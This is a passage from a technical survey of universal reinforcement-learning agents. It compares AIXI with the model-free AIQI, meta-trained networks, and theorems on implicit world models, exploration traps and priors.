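The theorem does not provide an agent that a computer could run, and Lattimore and Hutter show why this limitation is hard to avoid. For any computable deterministic policy, a program can compute the policy's next action and give a reward of 1 only for a different action. The policy then earns no reward, although the best possible value is 1.

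The same idea works against a randomised agent if a program can compute its action probabilities to any chosen accuracy. With two actions, the environment estimates these probabilities and rewards whichever action seems less likely. The agent then gets an average reward of at most slightly more than 0.5 per step, while a policy that always picks the rewarded action gets 1. So no computable agent, with or without a model, can be near-optimal in every computable environment when ε is well below 0.5.

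The reflective oracle places AIQI just beyond this limit. With a limit-computable oracle, a program can approximate AIQI's action probabilities ever more closely. But *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that limit computability requires no computable rate of convergence. There may therefore be no way to tell when an approximation is good enough to act on. AIQI could have a computable version for a smaller class of environments, but someone would have to find a class of return-predictors that meets the grain-of-truth condition for those environments.

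### Proposed extensions

Kim and Lee suggest replacing AIQI's uniformly random exploration with Thompson sampling or a knowledge-seeking method like Inq's. Either might avoid the wait for a long sequence of actions to occur by chance. But Cohen and colleagues note that Thompson sampling with environment models is weakly but not strongly asymptotically optimal, so a version for AIQI might also have a weaker guarantee.

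The current proof would not carry over directly to temporal-difference learning, which the paper also proposes, because the proof relies on predicting actual returns. A temporal-difference target includes the agent's own estimates of later values, which may be wrong.

Another proposal concerns semimeasures, which are probability assignments that may add up to less than 1 because some programs never produce an output. Kusum explains that Solomonoff induction uses them because a program can list the semimeasures that programs can approximate from below, but no program can list exactly the computable probability measures. An AIQI with semimeasures would need a rule for the missing probability, and the choice of rule could change which action looks best. Suppose a return-predictor gives a return of 0.5 a probability of 0.6 and a return of 0.75 a probability of 0.3. The Q-value is 0.525 if the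 missing 0.1 counts as a return of zero, and about 0.583 if the agent rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Kim and Lee also suggest looking for universal model-free agents that search policies directly, as ODPS does, but such an agent would have to work without restarts.

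## Neural networks trained by reward, and whether they hold a hidden model

No computer can run the ideal AIQI, and Kim and Lee tested AIQI-CTW only on small problems. Neural networks offer a more practical way to approximate AIXI without writing an environment model into the agent. In memory-based meta-learning, a designer draws many environments from a prior and trains one network, which has a memory, on all of them by model-free reinforcement learning. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts to each new environment through its memory alone.

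### Why the trained policy is Bayes-optimal

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explained why this procedure should lead to the Bayes-optimal agent for the chosen prior. At the start of each training episode, the designer draws an environment ν with probability w(ν) and clears the network's memory. The network doesn't learn which environment it is in, so its policy π can depend only on the history. Over many episodes, its average return approaches

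$$\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}=V^{\pi}_{\xi}$$

The left side is the policy's average value over the environments drawn. The right side is its value in the environment mixture ξ. The two are equal because ξ's probabilities are the same weighted average of the individual environments' probabilities. A policy that maximises average return in training therefore also maximises value in the mixture, so it is Bayes-optimal by definition. If the designer could draw environments from AIXI's prior and train without limit, the result would be AIXI.

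The network does not have to compute the mixture's weights, because the training data already reflect them. In the button game, a good B pays on 80 per cent of presses and a bad B on 20 per cent, with prior probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. In 1,000 episodes that open with B, the first press pays about 440 times, 320 times from a good button and 120 times from a bad one. Good buttons therefore account for about 73 per cent of these payouts, which matches the probability Bayes' rule gives for a good button after one payout. If the agent presses B again in those 440 episodes, it gets a payout in about 280 of them, or 64 per cent. A network that learns the average reward after "B, payout" therefore learns the mixture's forecast.

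Ortega and colleagues give a training algorithm based on Q-values. At each step, the network receives the last action, the last percept and its own memory state. It outputs an estimate q(a) for every action and a new memory state. Training reduces the squared difference

$$\bigl[r_t+q_{t+1}(a_{t+1})-q_t(a_t)\bigr]^2$$

by changing only the last term. Like SARSA, this uses the action the agent actually takes next, so the method is on-policy. The agent chooses action a with a probability proportional to e^(βq(a)), where β starts at zero and rises during training. With values of 1.1 for B and 1.0 for A, the agent picks B half the time at β = 0, 73 per cent of the time at β = 10, and almost always at β = 100. The gradual rise addresses the problem of careless second presses. As the agent's second press improves, its estimate for opening with B improves too.

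AIXI searches for the best plan under its mixture of environments before every action, whereas this network does the equivalent work once, during training. The designer still has to supply a prior, as a set of simulators to draw from. Training also needs many restarts, which AIXI's single unbroken history doesn't provide.

Restarts may not be necessary, however. Ortega and colleagues point out that if an agent has finitely many memory states, at least one must recur infinitely often in an endless stream of observations. The stretches between its recurrences can then serve as training episodes, each with a different starting condition. In this case, nobody controls what the agent learns to adapt to. The argument also concerns prediction from a source with finitely many states, and it offers no guarantee like AIQI's.

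A network trained this way also shares AIXI's weaknesses. If it is as impatient as the agent that pressed only A in the original button game, it never chooses B either. Random actions during training give it plenty of experience with B, but that experience only confirms that A is better on average. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents are also indifferent to risk, because they consider only the expected return, and that they treat unknown odds as if they were known. The paper changes the training procedure so that agents respond to risk and to gaps in their own knowledge.

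### Comparing trained and optimal agents

The equation above describes the best possible result of training, which a real network may not reach. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested how close networks get on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks, such as forecasting tosses of a coin with unknown bias. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payouts. Each episode lasted 20 steps. Mikulik and colleagues trained the bandit agents for 100 million steps with a model-free method that adjusts the policy directly, and repeated the training ten times for each task.

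The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. On the bandits, this means they had learned to balance trying an uncertain lever against using the one that seemed better. Different training runs started out differently but converged on the same behaviour. Networks without a memory, which saw only a short window of recent steps, did much worse.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' internal states. For a bandit with two levers that either pay or don't, an optimal agent needs to remember only four numbers, the successes and failures of each lever. There are about a trillion possible histories of 20 pulls but only 10,626 combinations of these counts for up to 20 pulls. A trained network's memory holds 512 numbers, and the network is not explicitly trained to count.

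Mikulik and colleagues tested whether the network keeps equivalent information by training a small translator from its memory states to those of the optimal agent. The optimal agent's decision rule, applied to the translated states, earned nearly the same reward as the network's own choices. Translation in the other direction was less accurate, probably because the networks store more than they need. For example, the coin flips heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, but a network may store them differently.

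The match between internal states is weak evidence on its own. On the bandits, even untrained networks had memory states that translated well, possibly because a large random network retains a trace of every input. Agreement in behaviour is more informative, since it shows that the trained network also uses the information correctly. The tasks were very simple, though. A lever's payout probability doesn't depend on earlier pulls, so the agents never had to plan through a changing world. Mikulik and colleagues caution that in more complex tasks, the optimal policy may be beyond what a network can represent or what training can find.

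### Training on random programs

AIXI's prior covers all computable environments, far more than a collection of bandits. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to approach that range for prediction. They ran random programs on a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can run any program, and trained networks to predict its output one symbol at a time. Short programs turn up more often, so the data reflect a simplicity prior that no one had to calculate.

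Grau-Moya and colleagues limited the length, running time and output of programs, all of which can otherwise be unbounded. They proved that as these limits and the amount of data grow, the best predictor for the training data approaches Solomonoff's. Most random programs produce dull output, but sampling from a different distribution raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. They also proved that such a change can preserve universality.

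One test evaluated the networks on 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols, generated by random context trees up to 24 levels deep. The optimal predictor for this data is context tree weighting (CTW), an algorithm that explicitly averages over all the trees. Larger networks did better, and the largest Transformer and the largest LSTM, two common network designs, matched CTW after learning from examples alone. Large Transformers trained on program output also carried over some of their skill to other prediction tasks.

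These networks predict but don't act. A planner could use one as its environment model, or AIQI could use one trained on returns as its return predictor. Either agent would inherit the network's errors, which may be concentrated in environments that were rare in training.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how large those errors can be. Suppose a network's average loss in training exceeds that of the ideal mixture by η bits per sequence. Averaged over environments drawn from the prior, the extra squared prediction error is at most proportional to η. In a single environment μ, however, it can be as large as a constant times

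$$\frac{\eta}{w(\mu)}$$

The proof uses a predictor that matches the mixture except after one rare opening sequence, where it guesses at random for a long time. If the mixture assigns the opening a probability of 2^−30 and η is 0.001 bits, the predictor can guess at random for about a million steps. In an environment that always starts with this opening, its total squared error would be above 500,000. The ideal mixture's total error in an environment with prior weight 2^−30 is on the order of 30.

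The same thing can happen with rewards. A network that acts optimally except in environments with a combined prior weight of one in a million, where it gets no reward, loses at most a millionth of its average return, so training would hardly correct the failure. AIQI's guarantee applies to each environment in its class, however improbable, but only in the long run. A meta-trained network can do well from its first step in a new environment, but its training only secures good average performance across environments.

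Designers can shift that protection by changing the training data. Li and Teng show that if no environment is more than C times as likely in use as in training, the average extra error is at most on the order of log C + Cη. Adding training examples of a rare but important kind of environment lowers C.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

The memory of a network trained to play bandits contains enough information to predict the next payout, even though its training did not require predictions. Whether this counts as a model depends on the definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous and covers predictors of an environment's dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, among others. An agent with an explicit model has a component that predicts percepts, and it uses those predictions to choose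 actions. An implicit model is information about the environment that someone could extract from the agent, whether or not any part of the agent predicts percepts.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good at enough long-range goals, its choices alone determine an approximate model of its environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that agents can do without internal models because the world is its own best model, but the proof shows that this can't be true of such agents.

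The theorem assumes an environment with at least two actions and finitely many states, which the agent can observe directly. The transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent receives a goal as input and chooses actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

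The agent must also be competent. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. Under these assumptions, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

$$\bigl|\hat P-P\bigr|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. Rare transitions are harder to recover. With P = 0.01, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than P, so an agent could have missed that transition altogether.

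The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability 0.3, and an observer wants to find out that probability. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways: turn left first and then open the door on at most r of its next ten pushes, or turn right first and then open it on more than r of them. With r = 2, the first option succeeds with probability 0.38 and the second with probability 0.62, so a perfect agent turns right. With r = 3, the first option succeeds with probability 0.65, so the agent turns left.

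The observer sees only which way the robot turns. Since the robot switches at r = 3, the success probability must be between about 0.26 and 0.36. More pushes narrow this interval. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, which widens the interval. Every state must be reachable from every other so that the agent can always return to the door for the next push.

Agents that pursue only immediate goals are an exception. If an agent prefers pushing to pulling, an observer learns that pushing is at least as likely to work, but either probability could still be anything from 0 to 1. Richens and colleagues proved that no method can narrow that range for an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach right after its first action. The bets work because their outcomes depend on how often something happens over many attempts.

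They also tested the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, training the agent ten times on different data. The agent failed completely at some goals, so it didn't meet the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell roughly as the inverse square root of the depth of the goals the agent could handle well on average. These results are encouraging, but the environment was too small to show whether the method can be applied to a large network.

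### Agents that randomise

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, so that the result also covers agents that choose at random and environments that the agent can observe only in part. This matters for AIQI, which never stops exploring.

Random choices make the estimates less precise. For δ = 0.1, P = 0.5 and goals of depth 201, his bound for randomising agents in observable environments is about 0.08, compared with 0.05 from the original theorem. He also requires δ to be below one half, because in the bets an agent that chooses between the two options by tossing a coin succeeds half the time. The best possible probability is at most 1, so the coin-tosser always achieves at least half of it, although its choices contain no information about the door.

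Cifuentes also showed that the agent can be less general. The number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, but the agent needs to handle just those that combine only two sequences, and their number grows exponentially. The error also shrinks faster with these goals, in proportion to (log n)/n.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The theorem shows that an observer could reconstruct a model from the agent's choices, but Richens and colleagues stress that it doesn't show whether the agent uses one to plan. Finding that out requires looking inside the agent.

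Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network, called DRC, is a general-purpose model-free agent with no built-in simulator or search.

Bush and colleagues first looked for concepts relevant to planning by training probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a concept from the network's activations. They then studied how plans form inside the network. The process resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at once and considers several routes in parallel. When they changed the activations that represented a plan, the agent's behaviour changed too, so the plans help to determine what the agent does. The plans appeared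 during training at the same time as the agent became able to benefit from extra computing time before acting.

This is the strongest evidence here that model-free training can produce something like the planning that AIXI does explicitly. The interventions matter most, because probes alone could pick up information the network doesn't use. But the study tested for plans, not for a complete set of transition probabilities. A network can represent which pushes lead to a solution without being able to predict the result of an arbitrary push. The study also covered only one network design in one game, where planning ahead is unusually important.

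### Does the theorem reach AIQI?

AIQI differs from the agents in the theorem in almost every respect.

| | Agent in the theorem | AIQI |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Many goals, each given as an input | One reward |
| Environment | Finite and unchanging, with every state reachable from every other | Any in its class, including ones with permanent traps |
| Required performance | Close to the best chance of success for every goal up to a given depth | Value eventually within ε of the best from the history it has reached |
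| Time horizon | No discounting | Later rewards count for less |

The most important difference is the objective. Suppose one of two buttons always gives a reward and the other never does, while a clock on the wall runs either forwards or backwards. Once AIQI has learned which button gives the reward, it presses that button except when it explores, whichever way the clock runs, so no method could recover the clock's direction from its choices. AIQI does keep the full history, so an observer could look up how the clock has moved, but AIQI's objective doesn't require it to learn to predict the clock from that history.

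One could object that a single reward can stand for many goals. An environment could display a new goal from time to time and give a reward of 1 when the agent achieves it. AIQI would have to become good at all the goals that keep appearing to do well there, and the theorem might then apply to its later behaviour.

Discounting limits this argument. Suppose the observer needs a bet over 100 pushes, and each push takes five steps, including going back to the door. The reward then arrives after about 500 steps. With γ = 0.99, it adds only about 0.00007 to the return, so an AIQI with ε = 0.1 could ignore the bet and still satisfy its guarantee. Bets over fewer pushes give less precise estimates, and a smaller ε requires AIQI to have a longer horizon, finer rounding and less exploration. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about AIQI with ordinary parameters, even in an environment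 with many goals.

AIQI's choices aren't the only place to look for a model, however. Its Q-value estimates can contain more information. Suppose the agent must guess the next bit of a sequence, gets a reward of 1 if it is right, and can't influence later bits. If the next bit is a one with probability p, and the guess doesn't change the agent's later guesses either, the two true Q-values differ by

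$$Q(1)-Q(0)=(1-\gamma)(2p-1)$$

With γ = 0.9 and a difference of 0.04, p must be 0.7. The agent's values reveal the probability itself, while its choice would reveal only that p is above one half, as with agents that have immediate goals. In this environment, predicting returns accurately amounts to predicting percepts, so AIQI would hold an implicit model of everything that matters for its next guess.

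### Simulators among the return-predictors

AIQI may also contain environment models in a more literal sense. Kim and Lee meet the grain-of-truth condition with a class that contains every return-predictor a program can estimate using a reflective oracle. Some of these programs simulate an environment. They take the history and an action, generate possible percepts and the agent's later actions for H steps, add up the rewards and output the probability of each return. A program that simulates the true environment and AIQI's own policy makes correct predictions. AIQI's mixture over return-predictors can thus include a hypothesis that works much like Self-AIXI, with one model of the world and one of the agent.

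AIQI won't necessarily come to rely on such a hypothesis. Many programs can predict the same returns, and a prior that favours short programs will favour those that leave out irrelevant details. In the clock example, a program that encodes only which button gives reward is shorter than one that also simulates the clock. If everything in the environment affects the reward, a full simulation could be the shortest accurate predictor.

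Even a simulator that keeps most of the weight in AIQI can be completely wrong about anything that doesn't affect the returns, because AIQI tests only its predictions of the returns. If two simulators agree about the buttons but disagree about the clock, they give every return the same probability, so Bayes' rule always multiplies their weights by the same factor. The ratio between their weights therefore never changes, no matter how often AIQI sees the clock. AIXI's mixture also predicts the clock's movements, so the wrong simulator would quickly lose its weight there.

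Kim and Lee's description of AIQI as model-free is justified under their definition, which concerns only explicit models. They conclude that asymptotic optimality doesn't require an explicit world model, while Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. These conclusions are compatible because Kim and Lee's concerns how an agent is built, and Richens and colleagues' concerns the information that a policy encodes.

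Richens and colleagues also argue that their result removes a key motivation for model-free methods, since an agent can't avoid learning a model. This is less convincing, because the theorem doesn't compare how hard it is to learn a model directly with how hard it is to acquire the same information through reward. An agent that pursues one reward can also ignore everything irrelevant to it, which leaves much less to learn in a world where most details don't matter.

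An implicit model can also be much harder to use than an explicit one. A planner with an explicit model can get the probability of a transition from it directly. An observer using the bets has to give the agent up to n either-or goals for each transition. The test environment has 20 states and 5 actions, and therefore 2,000 possible transitions, so bets over 50 attempts could require about 100,000 goals. AIQI doesn't accept goals as inputs, so an observer couldn't use this method on it without changing its environment.

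## What is lost without an environment model, and what is not

The table compares the agents covered so far. An agent "plans" if it searches for its best later actions before it acts.

| Agent | What it learns | Plans? | Environment model? | Where its guarantee holds | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Probabilities of percepts, from all computable environments | Yes | Yes | On average over those environments, weighted by its prior | None (uncomputable) |
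| MC-AIXI-CTW | Probabilities of percepts, from context trees | Yes | Yes | Forecasts converge if percepts depend on limited recent history in an unchanging way | Eight small problems, Pac-Man |
| ODPS | Average success of each program it runs | No | No | Restarting tasks with finitely many hidden states | One grid of 48 squares |
| hQL | A map from histories to states, and Q-values | No | No | None for the full method | Tiger, cheese maze, Pac-Man |
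| Compress and Control | States that preceded each return | No | Disputed | A fixed policy in a finite Markov decision process | Blackjack, three Atari games |
| Self-AIXI | Percepts and its own actions | No | Yes | General environments, under strong extra assumptions | Five small problems, with search added |
| Self-AIXI with random exploration | The same | No | Yes | Any class with the grain of truth | None |
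| Inq | Probabilities of percepts | Yes | Yes | All computable environments | Small grid worlds |
| AIQI | Its own returns | No | No | Any class with the grain of truth | None (uncomputable) |
| AIQI-CTW | Its own returns, from context trees | No | No | None | Three small problems |
| Meta-trained networks | A policy for a collection of environments | Not by design | Not by design | On average over that collection, if training fully succeeds | Fourteen prediction and bandit tasks |

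Besides lacking an environment model, AIQI differs from AIXI in taking random actions and in valuing each action by what AIQI itself will do afterwards. Inq and the repaired Self-AIXI have an environment model and a guarantee at least similar to AIQI's, so the missing model can't explain a weakness they share with AIQI.

### Learning from another agent's record

An agent may start with a record of someone else's behaviour, such as the logs of a human driver. In 2002, Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved that AIXI learns to act optimally from such a record whenever any policy can. Let π̃ be a policy that becomes optimal in every environment of the class. After a history h, AIXI's shortfall in the true environment μ satisfies

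$$V^*_\mu(h)-V^{\mathrm{AIXI}}_\mu(h)\;\le\;\frac{1}{w(\mu\mid h)}\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,\bigl[V^*_\nu(h)-V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu(h)\bigr]$$

AIXI has the highest value in the mixture, so its average shortfall over all environments is at most that of π̃. AIXI's shortfall in μ, multiplied by the weight of μ, is at most AIXI's average shortfall. For example, if μ has a weight of 0.5 and π̃ falls short by 0.01 on average, AIXI falls short by at most 0.02 in μ. With probability one, the weight of μ stays above some positive number as the history grows, so AIXI's shortfall in μ goes to zero if the average shortfall of π̃ does.

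The theorem gives no guarantee where no policy can succeed. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no policy is self-optimizing for the class of all computable environments if the earlier actions can be arbitrary. But if the earlier player gave every action at least some fixed positive probability at every step, the argument that AIQI's forecasts are accurate also applies to AIXI's mixture, so AIXI can learn from such a player in any computable environment.

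AIQI can't always do so. Kim and Lee construct a game in which AIQI fails even with a tolerance of ε, although its forecasts are accurate. The game consists of rounds of two presses, with a reward only after the second. For a horizon of H = 2, a discount factor of γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the construction gives these rewards and this record, if there are two buttons:

| First press | Second press | Reward | Share of rounds in the record |
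|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 1 | 7% |
| Left | Right | 0 | 43% |
| Right | Either | 0.267 | 50% |

The earlier player opens at random. After opening with left, it presses left again 13.3 per cent of the time, so opening with left earns an average reward of 0.133, half as much as opening with right. A reward one step ahead has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. AIQI therefore learns a Q-value of 0.033 for opening with left and 0.067 for opening with right, and these values remain different after rounding if M is above 30.

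AIQI presses right first unless it explores, although pressing left twice would give a reward of 1 in every round. It loses at least 0.15 in the next round alone, three times the tolerance, and about 0.24 in total if it keeps pressing right first. The same record contains two left presses in about one round in fifteen. AIXI's mixture learns from those rounds that pressing left twice gives a reward of 1, so AIXI does it immediately.

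A longer record doesn't help AIQI, because both estimates are already correct for the earlier player. A longer horizon doesn't help either. The earlier player's later rounds add the same expected amount to both estimates, so the gap between them remains.

AIQI can recover from this failure if it stays in control. Random exploration gives every finite sequence of actions a positive probability, so AIQI could have produced the old record itself. If it meets the conditions of its optimality theorem, it therefore becomes near-optimal from there with probability one. But this can take a long time. Suppose the record contains 1,000 rounds and the agent averages the returns after each opening. Left looks better only after about 91 new rounds in which the agent opens with left and then makes its own sensible second press. With τ = 0.001, it opens with left once in 2,000 rounds on average, so the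 correction takes about 180,000 rounds.

The missing environment model is only part of the cause. Self-AIXI would also undervalue opening with left if it trained its self-model on this record. But a designer could train only its environment model on the record and train the self-model on its own actions. AIQI has no separate models, so a designer couldn't do this.

### Whether off-policy learning could repair this

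Q-learning would solve the game from the same record without an environment model. It learns that after a first left, a second left is worth 0.5. Counting only the current round, it therefore values opening with left at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and opening with right at 0.067. Kim and Lee accordingly connect their proposed temporal-difference version of AIQI with the self-optimizing property in their slides.

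This is hard to extend to general environments, where histories never recur. According to *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, researchers have proved that temporal-difference agents learn non-Markov environments only in a few restrictive cases. The state-uniformity condition requires a suitable map from histories to states, which AIQI was meant to do without. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* assumes ergodic dynamics, in which long-run averages converge, but a general environment need not be ergodic.

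An agent without a table has to generalise from one history to another, and its value estimates may then not converge. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) studies estimates that are weighted sums of features. Under ergodicity assumptions, these converge when the agent evaluates a fixed policy, but Q-learning has no general guarantee of convergence. One condition that ensures it suggests that the exploring policy should stay close to always taking the action with the highest estimated value. Records of another agent's actions often don't come from such a policy. In the game above, the earlier player followed an opening left with the best press only 13 per cent of the time.

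Monte Carlo methods, which learn from completed returns as AIQI does, have a different correction called importance sampling. It gives more weight to returns that followed actions the learner would itself have chosen. Here, each round of left followed by left would count 7.5 times, and each round of left followed by right would not count at all. This would make the average for left correct. But the weights multiply, and ten such choices in a row would require a weight of more than 500 million, so the estimate would depend on the few sequences that happened to match the learner's choices.

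Off-policy learning could thus repair AIQI in environments with a few recurring situations. None of these methods has a proof for general environments.

### Exploring without weighing the risk

AIXI compares what it might gain from information with what it might lose, as it does before trying B in the two-button example. Suppose a safe button always gives a reward of 0.9, and an untried button either gives 1 forever or ends all reward. AIXI presses the untried button only if it assigns the good outcome a probability above 0.9.

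If one of its actions is fatal, AIQI will eventually take it, even with accurate forecasts, because it sometimes picks actions at random. With an exploration rate of τ = 0.001 and two actions, it takes the one it doesn't prefer with a probability of 0.0005 per step. If that action is fatal, AIQI takes it after 2,000 steps on average, and within 10,000 steps with a probability of more than 99 per cent.

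AIQI satisfies its guarantee both before and after the fall. After the fall, the best possible value is zero, and AIQI achieves it. Before the fall, with γ = 0.9, the danger lowers its value by only about 0.0045, far below a tolerance of 0.1, because discounting gives almost no weight to a fall some 2,000 steps ahead. Lattimore and Hutter noted in 2011 that an agent counts as optimal under their definitions even if its own policy led it into an inescapable "hell". They thought this was probably unavoidable for learning agents when some mistakes are permanent.

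AIQI can still learn that information is worth having, because its returns include the benefits of what it found out. In the repeated two-button game, it learns to open with B, but only after many rounds, whereas AIXI calculates this before the first press. When an opportunity to learn comes only once, AIQI has relevant experience only if it has met something similar before.

### Why better exploration doesn't remove the danger

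Cohen and colleagues proved that traps are a danger to asymptotically optimal agents in general. They assume that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability one, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps returning to a recognisable kind of situation from which some fixed plan would have at least a fixed probability of causing the event within a set number of steps.

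If the event is the agent's own destruction, then the agent either eventually destroys itself or reaches a point after which it never again has the opportunity to. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could lose the ability to destroy itself only by losing most of its other abilities.

The proof shows that such an agent must keep trying every sequence of actions for as long as the opportunity recurs. Suppose it tried some sequence n times and then never again, although the opportunity kept recurring. There is another computable environment that behaves identically until the agent has completed the sequence n + 1 times, and then gives maximal reward forever. The agent receives the same percepts in both environments, so it never completes the sequence again in the second one either. Each time it could complete the sequence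 with one more action and does not, its value is below the optimum by more than some fixed amount, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being fatal, the agent has less than a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 500 attempts.

This theorem does not quite apply to AIQI, because AIQI's shortfall need not go to zero. But its random exploration leads to the same result without the assumption about heaven. If a situation keeps recurring, AIQI eventually carries out every sequence of actions that remains available there.

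According to Cohen and colleagues, the agents Inq, Thompson sampling and BayesExp all have environment models but still explore in ways that get them destroyed or incapacitated. The danger therefore comes from the guarantee, and an environment model doesn't remove it. A model does affect how the agent takes risks. Inq explores less when it expects to learn less, so it has little reason to repeat an experiment whose result it can predict, while AIQI repeats such experiments at the same rate forever.

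A safer agent needs a more modest goal. Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose the action. It asks the mentor more often when it expects to learn more, but it is only as safe as the mentor. They proved that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking goes to zero. In a simple environment where mistakes were permanent and the mentor was weak, Mentee did better than both the mentor and earlier asymptotically optimal agents.

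Mentee uses its environment mixture to calculate how much it expects to learn, and AIQI has no such mixture. AIQI's proof also depends on every action having a minimum probability. An AIQI that explored only through a mentor would lose that minimum, and it could then keep misjudging actions that the mentor never takes.

### One reward and one policy

An agent can reuse an environment model when its goal changes. Suppose a robot has learned to bring parcels to one room and now has to bring them to another. If it plans with a model, it can keep its predictions of what each movement does, replace the reward, and search for a new plan. This works as long as the new reward depends on things the robot has learned to predict.

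AIQI forecasts returns for one reward, discount factor, horizon and policy, and its forecasts may no longer apply if any of these changes. The robot still has its full history, so it could recalculate its old returns with the new reward, as hQL relabels its history after changing its map. But those returns would reflect the movements of a robot on its way to the first room. Even if both routes begin with a left turn, left turns in the history will almost never have led to a delivery in the second room. The robot then has the same problem as an agent that takes over from another, except that the earlier actions were its own.

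This is the clearest loss from giving up the model, because it remains even if AIQI explores well and always learns from its own behaviour. It matters little for an agent with a single permanent reward, which is the case AIXI's theory considers.

### Simple returns and simple environments

AIXI's prior favours simple environments, while a similar prior for AIQI favours simple return-predictors. This helps AIQI if an environment contains many details that don't affect the reward, like the clock in the earlier example.

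A simple environment can have complicated returns. If each percept depends only on the latest action, a very shallow context tree can predict it. But the return over the next ten steps also depends on the agent's next nine actions, and those may depend on the entire history. The ideal AIQI can handle this because a return-predictor that simulates both the environment and AIQI is longer than the environment's own program by only a fixed number of bits. AIQI-CTW can't, because its trees contain only recent bits.

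AIQI's early estimates may also contradict one another. AIXI's values satisfy the Bellman equations because AIXI calculates them all from one mixture. AIQI learns its return forecasts in N separate mixtures, which may disagree until they converge. With γ = 0.9, one mixture might predict a return of 0.9 now while the next predicts 0.2 at the following step, whatever percept arrives. No environment could produce both, since even a reward of 1 now would give a return of only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. AIQI's first action, unlike AIXI's, may therefore not be the best one under any definite belief about the world.

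### What AIXI does not achieve either

AIXI may stop exploring too early. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always brings a reward of 0.5, while another brings 0 but may switch permanently to 1 at some unknown step. The agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to the switch never happening and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to it happening at step i. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

Trying the second action at the very first step, and returning to the first if it fails, is worth 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from never trying. After a failure at step 100, however, the probability that the second action will never pay is 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most

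$$\frac{102}{103}\times0.45+\frac{1}{103}\approx0.455$$

so a Bayes-optimal agent gives up. If the action starts to pay at step 1,000, that agent continues to receive half the possible reward forever. AIQI presses the unpromising button about once in 2,000 steps, discovers the change, and eventually prefers it. Cohen and colleagues consider AIXI's caution reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

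Hutter conjectured that AIXI would be at least weakly asymptotically optimal, that is, optimal on average over time. Lattimore and Hutter recount that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Their theorem about deterministic policies also covers AIXI, and Kim and Lee cite that theorem as ruling out strong asymptotic ε-optimality for every ε below 1/4.

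The published proof directly supports only a limit of 1/8. It uses the environment in which up gives 0.5 and down gives 0. In that environment, an agent loses at least 1/8 during a run of downs that takes up a quarter of the remaining weight. If its tolerance is larger than this, it could keep making such runs and would then discover the better reward in the second environment. An agent with a smaller tolerance has to stop, and loses at least 1/4 in the second environment. A randomised agent avoids this choice because it can give such a run a very small probability at every step, which keeps the expected loss small. AIQI's advantage over AIXI here thus comes from its random actions. Inq and the repaired Self-AIXI have the same advantage.

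Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments. If another policy takes a different action after some history, there is an environment that leads to that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever for the original policy's action and 0 forever for any other. The other policy does worse in that environment.

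A bad prior can do more damage. Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior, which can make AIXI follow any chosen computable policy π. They add an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives no reward ever again once it deviates. The new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu_{\text{dogma}}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

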